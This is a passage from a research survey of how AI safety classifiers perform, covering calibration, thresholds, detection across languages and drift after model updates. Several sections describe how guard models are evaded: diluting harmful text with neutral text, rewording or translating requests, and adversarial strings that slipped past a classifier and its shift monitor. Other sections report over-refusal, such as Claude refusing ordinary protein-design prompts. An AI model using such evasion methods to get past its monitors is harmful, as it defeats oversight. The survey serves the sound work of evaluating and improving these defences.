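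To test whether length alone caused the drop, Chen and colleagues also filled the space with copies of the harmful passage. Detection fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, compared with 76.0% to 25.1% in the matching test with neutral text, so most of the loss came from dilution by neutral text. As neutral text accumulated, the models' internal attention to the harmful passage dropped three- to fivefold, and the gap between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits shrank. Splitting the text into chunks and checking each one recovered part of the loss.

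Long contexts also affect assistants that carry out multi-step tasks. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports that these assistants' refusal rates shifted unpredictably with the length, type and position of the added text. Some models refused more often when text was added, possibly for reasons unrelated to safety training, so their higher refusal rates aren't clear evidence of better protection.

### Language, dialect and stated identity

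Researchers have often found weaker safeguards outside English, particularly in languages with little training text. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found a less uniform pattern. They tested 61 configurations of commercial models on 315 requests in each of ten languages, with ten replies per request. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, but 22 configurations were least safe in English. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of replies were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Most configurations differ from another only in their sampling settings, so the 22 represent far fewer separate models.

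Regardless of the average, requests in low-resource languages more often received mixed decisions across the ten replies, so testing each request only once would be least informative in those languages. Classifiers also have trouble with these languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports that specialised guard models perform worse than general-purpose models in African languages, both in missing harm and in flagging harmless text.

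There is less evidence on dialect. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models to complete sentences about politics, religion, race and gender. Refusals fell almost to zero when the instruction imitated African American or Singaporean English, and rose when a user writing in standard English claimed to be Black. The sentences weren't harmful requests, so these are mainly changes in false alarms. The dialect instructions also included an appeal for help that the standard version lacked, so it's hard to attribute the drop to dialect alone.

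A claimed profession can have a similar effect. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), small models refused more requests about criminal cases when the user mentioned being a lawyer or working for a supreme court. The researchers reworded these introductions to test whether the phrasing was responsible. Refusals still increased, but the size of the increase depended on the phrasing. One model, Apertus, refused 34 of 200 requests with the original lawyer introduction and 57 with the reworded one.

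### Did the meaning really stay the same?

The main objection to these results is that a rewording may change the meaning, especially if a model wrote it. Pinneri and Louizos tested their paraphrase judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. People had rated only 64% of the pairs it accepted as close in meaning. A much stricter setting raised this to 92% but rejected almost all genuine paraphrases.

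In one published example, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and the guard model's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. That rise is reasonable, because the new version implies that some people may enter. But changes in meaning can't explain all the variation, because scores also varied widely across the refusals that people had checked by hand.

*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) used a looser check on rewrites of 2,000 harmless prompts. The paper accepted any rewrite that scored at least 0.60 on an automatic similarity measure, where 1 means identical. A rewrite on the same topic as the original can pass this check even if it asks for something different.

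Angell and colleagues judged their rewrites "generally" equivalent but did not formally check them. One published rewrite omits the user's stated wish to trick a shop. But the objection that rewriting changes the request has less force here, because most of the published rewrites still ask for the same forbidden help. A harmful reply to one of those is a miss even if the wording has shifted slightly.

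Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and the speakers found noticeable problems in 11%. One translation turned hot-wiring a car into warming it. Some requests were harder to handle safely in one language than in another, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in these differences. The speakers also examined 30 perfect translations with extreme results and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. In five of those, the request had become less threatening or less specific, or its tone had changed.

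The studies of added text largely avoid the problem because they don't change the wording of the request or reply being judged. She et al. assumed that Wikipedia passages were harmless, while Chen et al. discarded any passage that one of several guard models flagged. That filter may exaggerate the effect somewhat, since it selects text that guard models rate as especially safe. Even so, a harmful passage is still harmful when surrounded by 30,000 neutral words, so a guard model that stops flagging it has made an error.

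## Can a classifier's score be trusted near the threshold?

A guard model's score usually ranks harmful text above harmless text, but it is often a poor estimate of the probability that the text is harmful. A simple rescaling corrects much of this error, but it doesn't change the ranking, so it can't help the model catch harmful requests that it ranks as safe. The threshold is also uncertain because developers estimate it from a sample of past requests. The false-alarm rate in use can be half their target, or one and a half times their target.

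### What calibration error measures

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match frequencies, so that about 70% of the requests it scores near 0.7 are harmful. The usual measure of how far it falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, a researcher sorts requests into bins by score and finds the gap in each bin between the mean score and the share of requests that are really harmful. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

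ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share harmful in bin b − mean score in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of requests in bin b and N is the total. Here is an invented example with 10,000 requests and three bins.

| Score | Requests | Mean score | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 9,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 600 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 400 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

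ECE = 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.06 × 0.10 + 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.019, or 1.9%.

Despite its low ECE of 1.9%, the classifier misses twice as many harmful requests as its scores predict if the threshold is 0.33. The system then lets through all 9,000 requests in the lowest bin, of which 180 are harmful, compared with the 90 predicted. Suppose ten of those 180 are severe. Scoring all ten at 0.95, and so catching them, would have lowered the ECE only from 1.9% to 1.8%. A classifier could even reach an ECE of zero by giving every request a score of 0.074, the overall share of harmful requests, but it would be useless as a filter.

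Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, found a real case of this when testing general-purpose open models as moderators on about 1,400 items from seven public datasets. Roughly half of the items were harmful. OLMo 2 7B had the lowest ECE of the five ranked models, at 12.7%, yet it missed 54% of the harmful items. Its ECE was 31.0% on harmful items and 6.3% on harmless ones. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest ECE, at 36.8%, but missed only 8% of the harmful items, although it also flagged 85% of the harmless ones. A developer who chose between these two by ECE alone would pick OLMo 2 7B, which missed almost seven times as many harmful items.

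Like Liu and colleagues, Hu calculates ECE by comparing the model's confidence in its own verdict with how often that verdict is right. A score of 0.1 therefore counts as 90% confidence in "safe". *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) supplements ECE with an "overconfident error rate", the share of items that a guard model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. This rate is more relevant to severe misses, because lowering the threshold a little won't catch a harmful request that scores 0.05, but it still counts false alarms together with misses.

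### Early findings and attempted fixes

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested the calibration of nine guard models, including three versions of Llama Guard, on public datasets of requests and replies. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for requests (WildGuard) and 11.4% for replies (MD-Judge). The models were generally overconfident. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, for example, gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence but were right less often than that.

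Accurate models could still be badly calibrated. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. F1 combines the share of harmful items a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Calibration also depended on which assistant had written the reply. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on replies from Qwen and 39.4% on replies from Zephyr, so a company that replaces its assistant may end up with worse calibration even if it doesn't change the guard model.

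Another test suggests that some guard models were not really scoring the reply. Liu and colleagues replaced replies with a blank space and had three Llama Guard models classify the blank reply as safe or unsafe. The average probability of "safe" was about 63% after a harmless request and between 16% and 29% after a harmful one.

They then tried three fixes that don't require retraining. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant T, chosen on labelled examples. With the notation used earlier for the "unsafe" and "safe" logits,

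score = e^(u/T) / (e^(u/T) + e^(s/T)).

In temperature scaling, a logit gap of 2 gives a score of 0.88 when the temperature T is 1 and 0.73 when T is 2, so raising T reduces overconfidence. Contextual calibration gives the guard model an empty input, measures its bias towards "safe" or "unsafe", and corrects for it. Batch calibration estimates the bias from a batch of unlabelled examples instead.

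Temperature scaling reduced the average ECE on replies for eight of the nine models, but by at most 3.3 percentage points. Contextual calibration lowered the average ECE on requests for five of six models but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. Batch calibration usually did worse than contextual calibration on requests. No method brought any model's average ECE below 11%.

Temperature scaling may have given weak results partly because Liu and colleagues fitted T on one small collection and applied it to all the others. Hu fitted T on half of the pooled items, which cut the ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The best values of T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. The highest value, for the most overconfident model, lowers a verdict's confidence from 99.99% to 74%.

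Rescaling keeps the requests in the same order. If the system flags whatever scores above 0.5, no decision changes, and OLMo still misses 54% of harmful items. At other thresholds, rescaling can change decisions unintentionally. With a threshold of 0.8, the request that fell from 0.88 to 0.73 would get through unless the developer lowered the threshold to 0.67.

Newer models are better calibrated, but only on some data. Lek and colleagues built a guard model that compares how probable the text would be if it were safe with how probable it would be if it were harmful. Its average ECE was 8.8%, compared with 13.8% for Qwen3Guard. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns scores instead of text. Jev's developer advertises these scores as calibrated, but their ECE was 3.4% on one collection of moderation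 prompts and 18.3% on another. Developers therefore have to measure calibration on the traffic their classifier will receive.

Even a badly calibrated score can help show which decisions are doubtful. When Hu set aside the half of the items on which each model was least confident, as if for human review, the error rate on the rest fell for every model. It fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma 2 9B, but only from about 32% to 25% for OLMo, because OLMo made many of its errors with high confidence. For the same reason, human review of borderline scores misses any severe request that the classifier confidently scored as safe.

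### Scores stuck at zero and one

Some guard models write out a chain of reasoning before they give a verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, July 2026) compares one of these, GuardReasoner-VL, with ResponseGuard, a smaller model that Na trained to output a score directly. Both can check replies to requests that include images. At their ordinary settings, they detected harmful replies about equally well, with F1 scores of 76.6% for GuardReasoner-VL and 77.3% for ResponseGuard.

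ResponseGuard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling, while 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were zero or one. When Na allowed the reasoning guard to flag only 1% of harmless cases, its recall (the share of harmful cases it catches) fell to about a tenth of its previous value.

Suppose 40 of 1,000 harmless replies score exactly 1, as do most of the harmful ones. A 1% false-alarm budget allows ten flags on harmless replies, but a threshold of 1 flags all 40, and any higher threshold flags nothing. Saturated scores are just as unhelpful to a developer who would accept more false alarms to prevent severe misses, because the only threshold that catches a harmful reply scoring 0 also flags every harmless reply.

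The scores probably pile up because the verdict follows from the reasoning. Once a model has written that a reply is harmful, its verdict is almost certain to be "harmful", so the score reflects only the chain of reasoning the model wrote on that run. Na sampled five chains per item and found that two chains for the same item led to opposite verdicts 2.5% of the time for text and 7.8% for images. A score near 1 can therefore fall to near 0 on the next run, and the score does not show this enforcement variance. Averaging several runs would produce intermediate scores, but the reasoning guard already took about ten seconds per verdict, compared with 0.07 seconds for ResponseGuard.

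Na tested only one reasoning guard, but *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern in larger and more recent models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and the paper's own Iris classifier, which outputs scores without reasoning, had nearly equal F1 scores on requests, at 88.5% and 88.8%. But when each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, DeepSeek caught 46.6% of the harmful ones and Iris caught 78.6%.

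These figures come from the developer's own benchmark, which uses the policy Iris was trained on. Some general-purpose models also held up better than DeepSeek. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, caught 66.1% under the same limit. Iris caught 61.1% of requests about chemical weapons, while the best of the other models caught 65.6%, and Iris also trailed in cyber offence. A classifier can therefore have well-spread scores and the best overall result, yet catch less than another model in the categories where a miss is most likely to be severe. Ovalle and colleagues advise users to treat the default threshold of 0.5 as a starting point and to set their own using a labelled sample of their conversations.

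### How strictness changes the right threshold

Companies may reasonably want different thresholds because they allow different content. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to score severity from 0 to 100, so that a company could change its strictness by moving the threshold. A strict policy allows only benign content and uses a threshold of 20. A moderate policy also allows low-severity content and uses 40, and a loose one allows everything below high severity and uses 60.

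The test of this idea used 2,000 requests and 2,000 replies, which annotators sorted into five levels of severity. Each rival guard model used its best threshold for each policy, chosen on separate examples. The table gives F1 scores on requests.

| Guard model | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | 84.0% | 83.1% | 78.3% |
| FlexGuard, thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 | 80.6% | 83.6% | 76.6% |
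| Qwen3Guard 8B | 83.0% | 75.2% | 67.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.7% | 54.0% | 56.6% |

Qwen3Guard does well under the strict policy and poorly under the loose one, even with a threshold chosen for each. This is probably because its score reflects how likely a text is to be harmful, not how severe the harm would be. If it scores a crude insult higher than a veiled request for a poison, no threshold will block the request and allow the insult.

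The comparison between columns exaggerates the problem, however, because half of the items count as harmful under the strict policy and only a quarter under the loose one, and a smaller harmful share tends to lower F1. A filter that flagged everything would score 66.7% under the strict policy and 40% under the loose one. Llama Guard 3's strict score is also 66.7%, so its best threshold may have flagged nearly everything. Comparing classifiers within the loose column avoids this flaw, and FlexGuard leads Qwen3Guard there by 11 points. A score that tracks severity is more useful to a developer mainly worried about severe misses, but Ding and colleagues tuned the threshold to maximise F1, which gives a severe miss no more weight than a mild one.

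### The threshold is an estimate

Suppose a developer wants a false-alarm rate of 1%. The natural method is to score 1,000 benign requests and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score, so that exactly 1% of the sample scores at or above it. The rate on new requests will differ, because a different sample of 1,000 would have had a different tenth-highest score.

The size of this error doesn't depend on the classifier. Replace each benign request's score with the share of all benign traffic that scores higher. If there are no ties, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the realised false-alarm rate is the tenth-smallest of 1,000 such numbers. In general, as Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, sets out, the rate above the r-th highest of m benign scores follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution. Here that is Beta(10, 991), with

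mean = 10 / 1,001 ≈ 1.0%

standard deviation = √(10 × 991 / (1,001² × 1,002)) ≈ 0.3 percentage points.

About 95% of the time, the realised false-alarm rate falls between 0.5% and 1.7%. On a million harmless requests a day, that is about 5,000 to 17,000 false alarms. If the threshold lands too high by chance, the system raises fewer false alarms than planned but misses more harmful requests. Halving the standard deviation of the realised rate takes four times as many benign requests.

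A developer who wants to be 95% sure of staying within 1% has to aim lower. With 1,000 benign requests, the right choice is the fifth-highest score, which gives an average false-alarm rate of only 0.5% and lets more harmful requests through. With too few benign requests, even the highest score in the sample isn't a safe choice. The minimum sample for a false-alarm budget α and an allowed chance of error δ is

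m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For a 5% chance of error, that means 59 benign cases for a 5% budget and 299 for a 1% budget.

Gao found that some test data don't meet even this requirement. In one of the study's four settings, a monitor read a language model's activations to predict when an AI agent working in a web browser would fail at its task. It ranked cases well, giving a failed run a higher score than a successful one about 87% of the time. But there were only 23 independent benign cases for setting the threshold, too few for a 5% budget or even a 10% one, which needs 29, so Gao's procedure set no threshold. Running the same tasks more often wouldn't have helped, because runs of the same task tend to resemble each other and don't count as independent cases.

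The false alarm rate also depends on what counts as one case. A monitor that checks an agent at every step, or a reply after every sentence, has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, ten checks have a 40% chance of at least one. When Na ran ResponseGuard after every sentence with a threshold of 0.5, it stopped 95% of harmful replies before they finished, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. The developer has to set the threshold based on whole replies or whole tasks, because users notice errors at that level.

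### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Messoudi and Mansar test a way to choose a threshold that limits harm among the requests a system allows. They measure risk as the share of allowed requests that are harmful, which is 2% in the three-bin example above (180 of 9,000). This share equals the mean score of the allowed requests (1%) plus the average amount by which those scores understate the real frequency of harm (1%). If the scores were perfectly calibrated, the second part would be zero, and a developer could cap the risk at 5% by setting the threshold at 0.05. A low ECE does not guarantee that cap, because ECE averages over all requests and the risk depends only on the allowed ones.

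Their method, called Learn Then Test, needs a labelled sample that played no part in building the classifier. The developer also fixes a list of candidate thresholds in advance and tests them in order, starting with the strictest. For each one, let N be the number of sample requests it would allow and K the number of those that are harmful. If the true risk were exactly the budget α, the chance of seeing K or fewer harmful requests would be

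p = Σ C(N, k) α^k (1 − α)^(N − k), summed from k = 0 to K.

A small p is evidence that the true risk is below the budget. The developer moves to the next threshold as long as p is at most δ (here 10%), stops at the first failure, and uses the most permissive threshold that passed. With a 5% budget, a threshold passes if it allows at least 45 sample requests with none harmful, or at least 77 with one harmful. If no threshold passes, the system blocks everything.

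The researchers compared this with two simpler rules on six collections, four about safety and two about document search. The naive rule assumes the scores are calibrated and sets the threshold equal to the budget. The empirical rule picks the most useful threshold whose risk in the sample is within the budget.

| Rule | Settings with a measurable risk | Over budget | Mean excess |
|---|---|---|---|
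| Naive | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 points |
| Empirical | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 points |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 points |

The empirical rule exceeds the limit on new data about half the time, though usually by little, because it goes as close to the limit as the sample allows. The naive rule can fail badly. With a 5% budget, 78% of the prompts that one model allowed were harmful. The naive rule can also be too cautious. On one collection with a 15% budget, it let Jev allow 69% of harmless prompts, while Learn Then Test safely raised this to 97%.

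The method succeeds partly because it certifies no threshold in hard cases. It certified none in 129 of 282 settings, and with a 5% budget it certified one for only 10 of 47 combinations of model and collection. In the settings where it did certify a threshold, the classifier separates harmful from harmless requests well, and the simpler rules would probably do better there than they do overall.

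The procedure is guaranteed to have at most a 10% chance of choosing a threshold whose true risk exceeds the budget. This guarantee holds only if the sample is correctly labeled and drawn independently from the same population as the requests the system will face. Grading errors, covered in a later section, can make the labels wrong. Gao shows that the false-alarm rate can far exceed the budget when the population differs. In a test of agents that met malicious instructions hidden in their tools' output, thresholds certified for a 10% false-alarm budget produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on new cases. If the new cases had come from the same population, a rate that high would have had a probability of about 0.2%. An attacker can deliberately change the population by rewording a request until it scores low.

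The choice of which risk to limit matters as much as the assumptions. In the four safety collections, between 44% and 67% of the test items were harmful. On a public service where one request in 10,000 is harmful, a filter that blocks nothing would meet every budget in the study, because only 0.01% of the allowed requests would be harmful. A developer worried about severe misses needs to limit the miss rate among severe requests instead. The arithmetic is the same as for benign requests. Showing with 95% confidence that a fixed threshold misses at most 5% of severe requests takes 59 independent examples of such requests, all of them flagged. Showing that it misses at most 0.1% takes 2,995.

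## What happens when the model, the tasks or the traffic change?

A threshold that works today can stop working when the company updates the assistant or the classifier, or when users start asking for different things. An update can change many individual decisions without changing the average miss rate. A change in what users ask for can multiply false alarms even if both models stay the same. In one simulation, a classifier that used a model's internal numbers failed completely after a seemingly tiny disturbance, but similar classifiers have held up much better after real updates.

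### What changes, and who can see it

Replacing the assistant model can make an unchanged classifier less reliable. A classifier that uses the assistant's activations was trained on the old model's activations and now receives the new model's. One that uses only text now receives replies in a new style. Updating the classifier itself can change the score it gives to identical text. When only the traffic changes, the classifier treats each text as before, but its rates of misses and false alarms can still change because the mix of texts is different.

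An outsider can send a service the same prompts every few weeks and record which decisions change. This detects updates but usually can't show whether the assistant or a classifier caused the change. Some services return an error or an empty reply instead of a refusal in the assistant's own words, which is a clue to the cause. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports such service-level refusals for 9.5% of replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, and none from open models by Meta, Mistral and Qwen. OpenAI's moderation service is easier to audit because developers can call it separately from the assistant. Outsiders can't see changes in traffic because only the company sees what other users ask.

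### A simulated update

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated an update to the model underneath a classifier. They took 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and had a small Qwen model turn each one into an embedding, a list of 896 or 1,024 numbers that represents the text. They scaled every embedding to a length of 1 and trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments. Then they froze the classifier and added random noise to the embeddings of new comments:

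new embedding = (old embedding + noise), rescaled to length 1.

The noise in each coordinate came from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The researchers raised σ in steps and measured how well the classifier still ranked the comments, using a figure called ROC-AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one:

AUC = (harmful–harmless pairs in which the harmful item scores higher) / (all such pairs).

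If two harmful items score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful item scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 75%. Ties normally count as half. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. AUC stands for the area under the curve, here the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold.

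Noise below σ = 0.01 lowered the AUC by less than five points, but at σ = 0.02 the AUC fell from 85% to 50%. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had confidence above 80%. A company that monitored only average confidence would see a modest drop while the classifier performed no better than chance. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that companies should retrain such classifiers with every model update and test them on fresh labelled examples.

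### How realistic is the noise?

The disturbance turned the embedding by roughly 31°, not by about 1° as Sahoo and colleagues describe. An embedding of length 1 with 896 coordinates has a typical coordinate of only about 0.033, so noise of 0.02 in each is substantial. The total length of the noise is about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, which is 60% of the embedding's own length.

Even that doesn't fully explain the collapse. A typical score is about 1.7 times the standard deviation of the noise, according to the paper's formula for signal and noise. Noise of that size would push a comment with a typical score across the decision boundary only about 5% of the time, far too rarely to reduce the classifier to guessing.

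Real updates also change the model once for all texts, rather than adding fresh random noise to each one. The paper tests two disturbances of this kind, a shift in one fixed direction and a rotation, and reports a similar collapse at the largest sizes. The result for the shift is puzzling, because adding the same small vector to every embedding should move all the scores by a similar amount and barely reorder them. The paper warns that real updates may behave differently, and lists their true size among its open questions.

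Results from real successor models are more encouraging. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to two descendants of each, the developer's own chat model and a model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On prompts designed to separate real harm from alarming words, the probes' AUC was still 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier that saw only the text. On another test set, however, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful.

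Moving a probe between unrelated models is harder, and *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) found that the simplest probes, which have no settings to tune, transferred best. These results suggest that a routine update is unlikely to make a probe fail completely, at least within a model family. But AUC measures only how well the scores rank examples, and scores can keep their order while crossing a fixed threshold, so a developer who reuses a probe on a new model also has to check the threshold.

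### A threshold that didn't survive new tasks

A threshold can stop working when the task changes, even without any update. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested DonkeyRail, a public guardrail for AI agents that handle email. DonkeyRail compares an agent's reply with the documents it retrieved and flags replies that copy too much, because copying can be a sign that a planted instruction is spreading from one agent to the next.

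Xiao set the guardrail's threshold using 192 legitimate replies from each of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. The rule allowed at most three alerts, and there were none. If the replies were independent, zero alerts in 192 would put the false-alarm rate below about 1.6% with 95% confidence. Xiao then gave the models the same four broad kinds of task with new request templates and document formats. The guardrail flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies from Luna (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from Sol (35.9%).

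Templates and formats changed together, so the experiment can't show which was responsible. In an earlier run whose calibration and test cases shared templates, the calibrated threshold raised no false alarms. The stricter threshold also made the guardrail miss more real cases. It caught one of the 19 Luna replies that passed a planted instruction on to two further agents, compared with 11 at the default threshold of 0.5.

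At the default threshold, the false-alarm rate depends strongly on the mix of tasks. For Sol, this threshold flagged all 96 replies in which the user had asked for a quotation or a reused template, and two of the other 96. If such copying tasks grew from 10% to 50% of legitimate traffic, the false-alarm rate would rise from about 12% to 51%.

### Detecting a change in traffic

A company rarely learns straight away which of its classifier's decisions were wrong, but it has the scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested whether the scores alone can reveal a change. The main method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample from normal traffic:

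D is the largest gap, across all scores x, between the share of recent scores and the share of reference scores that are at or below x.

Suppose 90% of the reference scores are 0.2 or lower, but only 60% of recent scores are. Then D is at least 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold that Leong set using streams in which nothing changed.

Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests, Singaporean English or public jailbreaks. The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 runs across four classifiers. Leong counted 86.8% of the runs as valid detections. In the rest, an alarm came before the change or in a matching stream that had no change. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 requests. Averaged over both window sizes, the delay ranged from about 24 requests for one small classifier on jailbreaks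 to 94 for Llama Guard 3 on Singaporean English.

The monitor raised a false alarm on 2.0% to 9.5% of unchanged 500-request streams, depending on the classifier. Even at 2%, a service that monitored a million requests a day in streams of this size would get about 40 false alarms daily. When Leong calibrated the monitor on one source of harmless prompts and then mixed in ordinary code, creative writing and long conversations, the false-alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

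The main test also made the change easy to detect, because the stream switched almost entirely from harmless to harmful prompts. In a simulation where the new prompts made up only part of the traffic, the KS test needed a share of 20% to detect the change four times out of five. Two other methods add up evidence over time. One of them, CUSUM, keeps a running total of small deviations from normal, and in the same simulation it detected a share of 4% after about 930 requests. But in two runs on mixed harmless traffic, its false alarm rate was near 100% in one and 6.6% in the other.

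The scan martingale tracks the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets that each new score will be unusual. It raises an alarm when the winnings grow large, which should rarely happen if nothing has changed. It kept false alarms at or below 1% without separate tuning for each classifier, but it was sometimes much less sensitive than the KS test. In a test where the share of new prompts climbed gradually to 20%, it detected the change in 13% of streams for Llama Guard 3, compared with 97% for the KS test.

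None of these methods would detect a few severe requests among thousands of ordinary ones. They can also miss larger attacks that lower scores. Leong used an automated search to find strings of text that made one classifier rate harmful prompts as safe. When the new traffic came from 22 of these prompts, that classifier's own monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, because most of the scores looked like those of harmless requests.

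### Can the classifier adapt after an alarm?

Leong also tested conformal adaptation, which is meant to make a classifier's uncertainty estimates accurate again after an alarm. A conformal method returns a set of plausible labels instead of one verdict. The set can contain "safe", "harmful", both or neither. Past cases with known labels are used to set how unlikely a label must be before the method drops it. Leong aimed for 90% coverage, meaning that the set contains the correct label 90% of the time. If the set contains both labels or neither, the system abstains and can pass the case to a person.

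The 90% figure depends on new cases resembling the old ones. After an alarm, the method tries to compensate by giving more weight to old cases that look like the new traffic. It finds these cases by training a second model on the classifier's embeddings to tell old texts from new. The table shows coverage when the traffic changed to paraphrased harmful prompts.

| Classifier | Before the change | After, no adaptation | After, with adaptation |
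|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% |

Adaptation helped one classifier and did almost nothing for the other three. Those three have embeddings with 768 to 4,096 coordinates, and with only 300 old cases, the second model could separate old cases from new ones perfectly. It classified no old case as similar to the new traffic, so every old case received the same minimum weight, which has the same effect as not reweighting.

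Compressing the embeddings to 32 coordinates before the comparison made the method work again on the jailbreak prompts, raising coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. But a method can raise coverage by returning both labels more often, and Leong did not measure how often the system abstained. The test was also unusual because every old case was harmless and every new one harmful, and reweighting old cases isn't designed to correct for that change. The results therefore don't show that the method would restore good decisions in a live service.

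### Comparing two versions

The simplest check after an update is to run the old and new versions on the same test set and count the decisions that differ. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a proposal for evaluating deployed language models, define this as the probability that two successive versions choose different outcomes for a request. On a fixed test set,

disagreement = (requests whose decision changed) / (all requests in the set).

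Here is an invented example with 1,000 harmful requests.

| | New version stops | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version stops | 910 | 40 |
| Old version misses | 40 | 10 |

Both versions miss 50 of the 1,000 harmful requests, so the miss rate stays at 5%. But the update added 40 misses and removed 40 others, so the versions disagree on 8% of the requests. In general, if an update adds *a* misses and removes *b* among *N* harmful requests, the disagreement is (*a* + *b*)/*N*, while the miss rate changes by only (*a* − *b*)/*N*. If three of the 40 new misses are severe and none of the 40 removed ones were, the update has made the system more dangerous without changing the miss rate.

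Some decisions would differ between runs even without an update. A request with a miss probability of p gets different decisions on two independent runs with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is 10%. A developer therefore needs to compare two runs of the old version first, or take the majority decision over several runs. Abbas and colleagues point out that the statistic also doesn't count changes within a category. If both versions answer a request but only the new one gives dangerous detail, the request counts as unchanged.

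Weidener and colleagues gave three versions of Claude Opus the same 141 protein-design prompts, five times each. Between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, three individual tries changed to refusal and three changed the other way, but no majority decision changed. Between 4.6 and 4.7, the majority decision changed for 23 prompts (16%), always towards refusal. Of these, 21 concerned ordinary human proteins, for which refusals rose from 33.3% to 76.6%. The refusal rate for the most dangerous proteins stayed at 100% across all three versions, so a developer tracking only misses on those proteins would not have noticed the change. Almost all the Claude refusals carried the same safety-policy reason, so a change in the filter may explain the increase.

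### Audits of commercial services

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* is the most detailed public audit and covers the summer of 2025. Every two weeks, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages about social issues. They also sent the same pages to OpenAI's moderation service every week. Encyclopedia text is mostly harmless, so the audit measures changes in false alarms, not misses.

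The moderation service's decisions stayed constant between published updates, but every assistant's refusals changed over time. In the second half of August, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on one group of pages about Israel rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 and the moderation service showed no such rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%. OpenAI had announced neither change. The groups were small, and the abortion increase came from just two pages.

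For 5.6% of pages, GPT-4.1 answered in some rounds and refused in others, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5 and 0.2% or less for DeepSeek. These figures mix drift with random variation, because the auditors sent each page only once per round. In mid-August, the auditors also began to shorten and resend pages that a model had refused as too long. This change could have looked like drift too, since length was the stated reason for most of GPT-4.1's refusals.

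In audits of successive releases, newer models don't consistently refuse more or less than older ones. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that average behaviour varies less within a model family than between families. For example, wrongful refusals rose only from 6.6% in Llama 2 7B to 8.6% in Llama 3.1 8B. But the Opus comparison shows that large jumps can also occur within a family.

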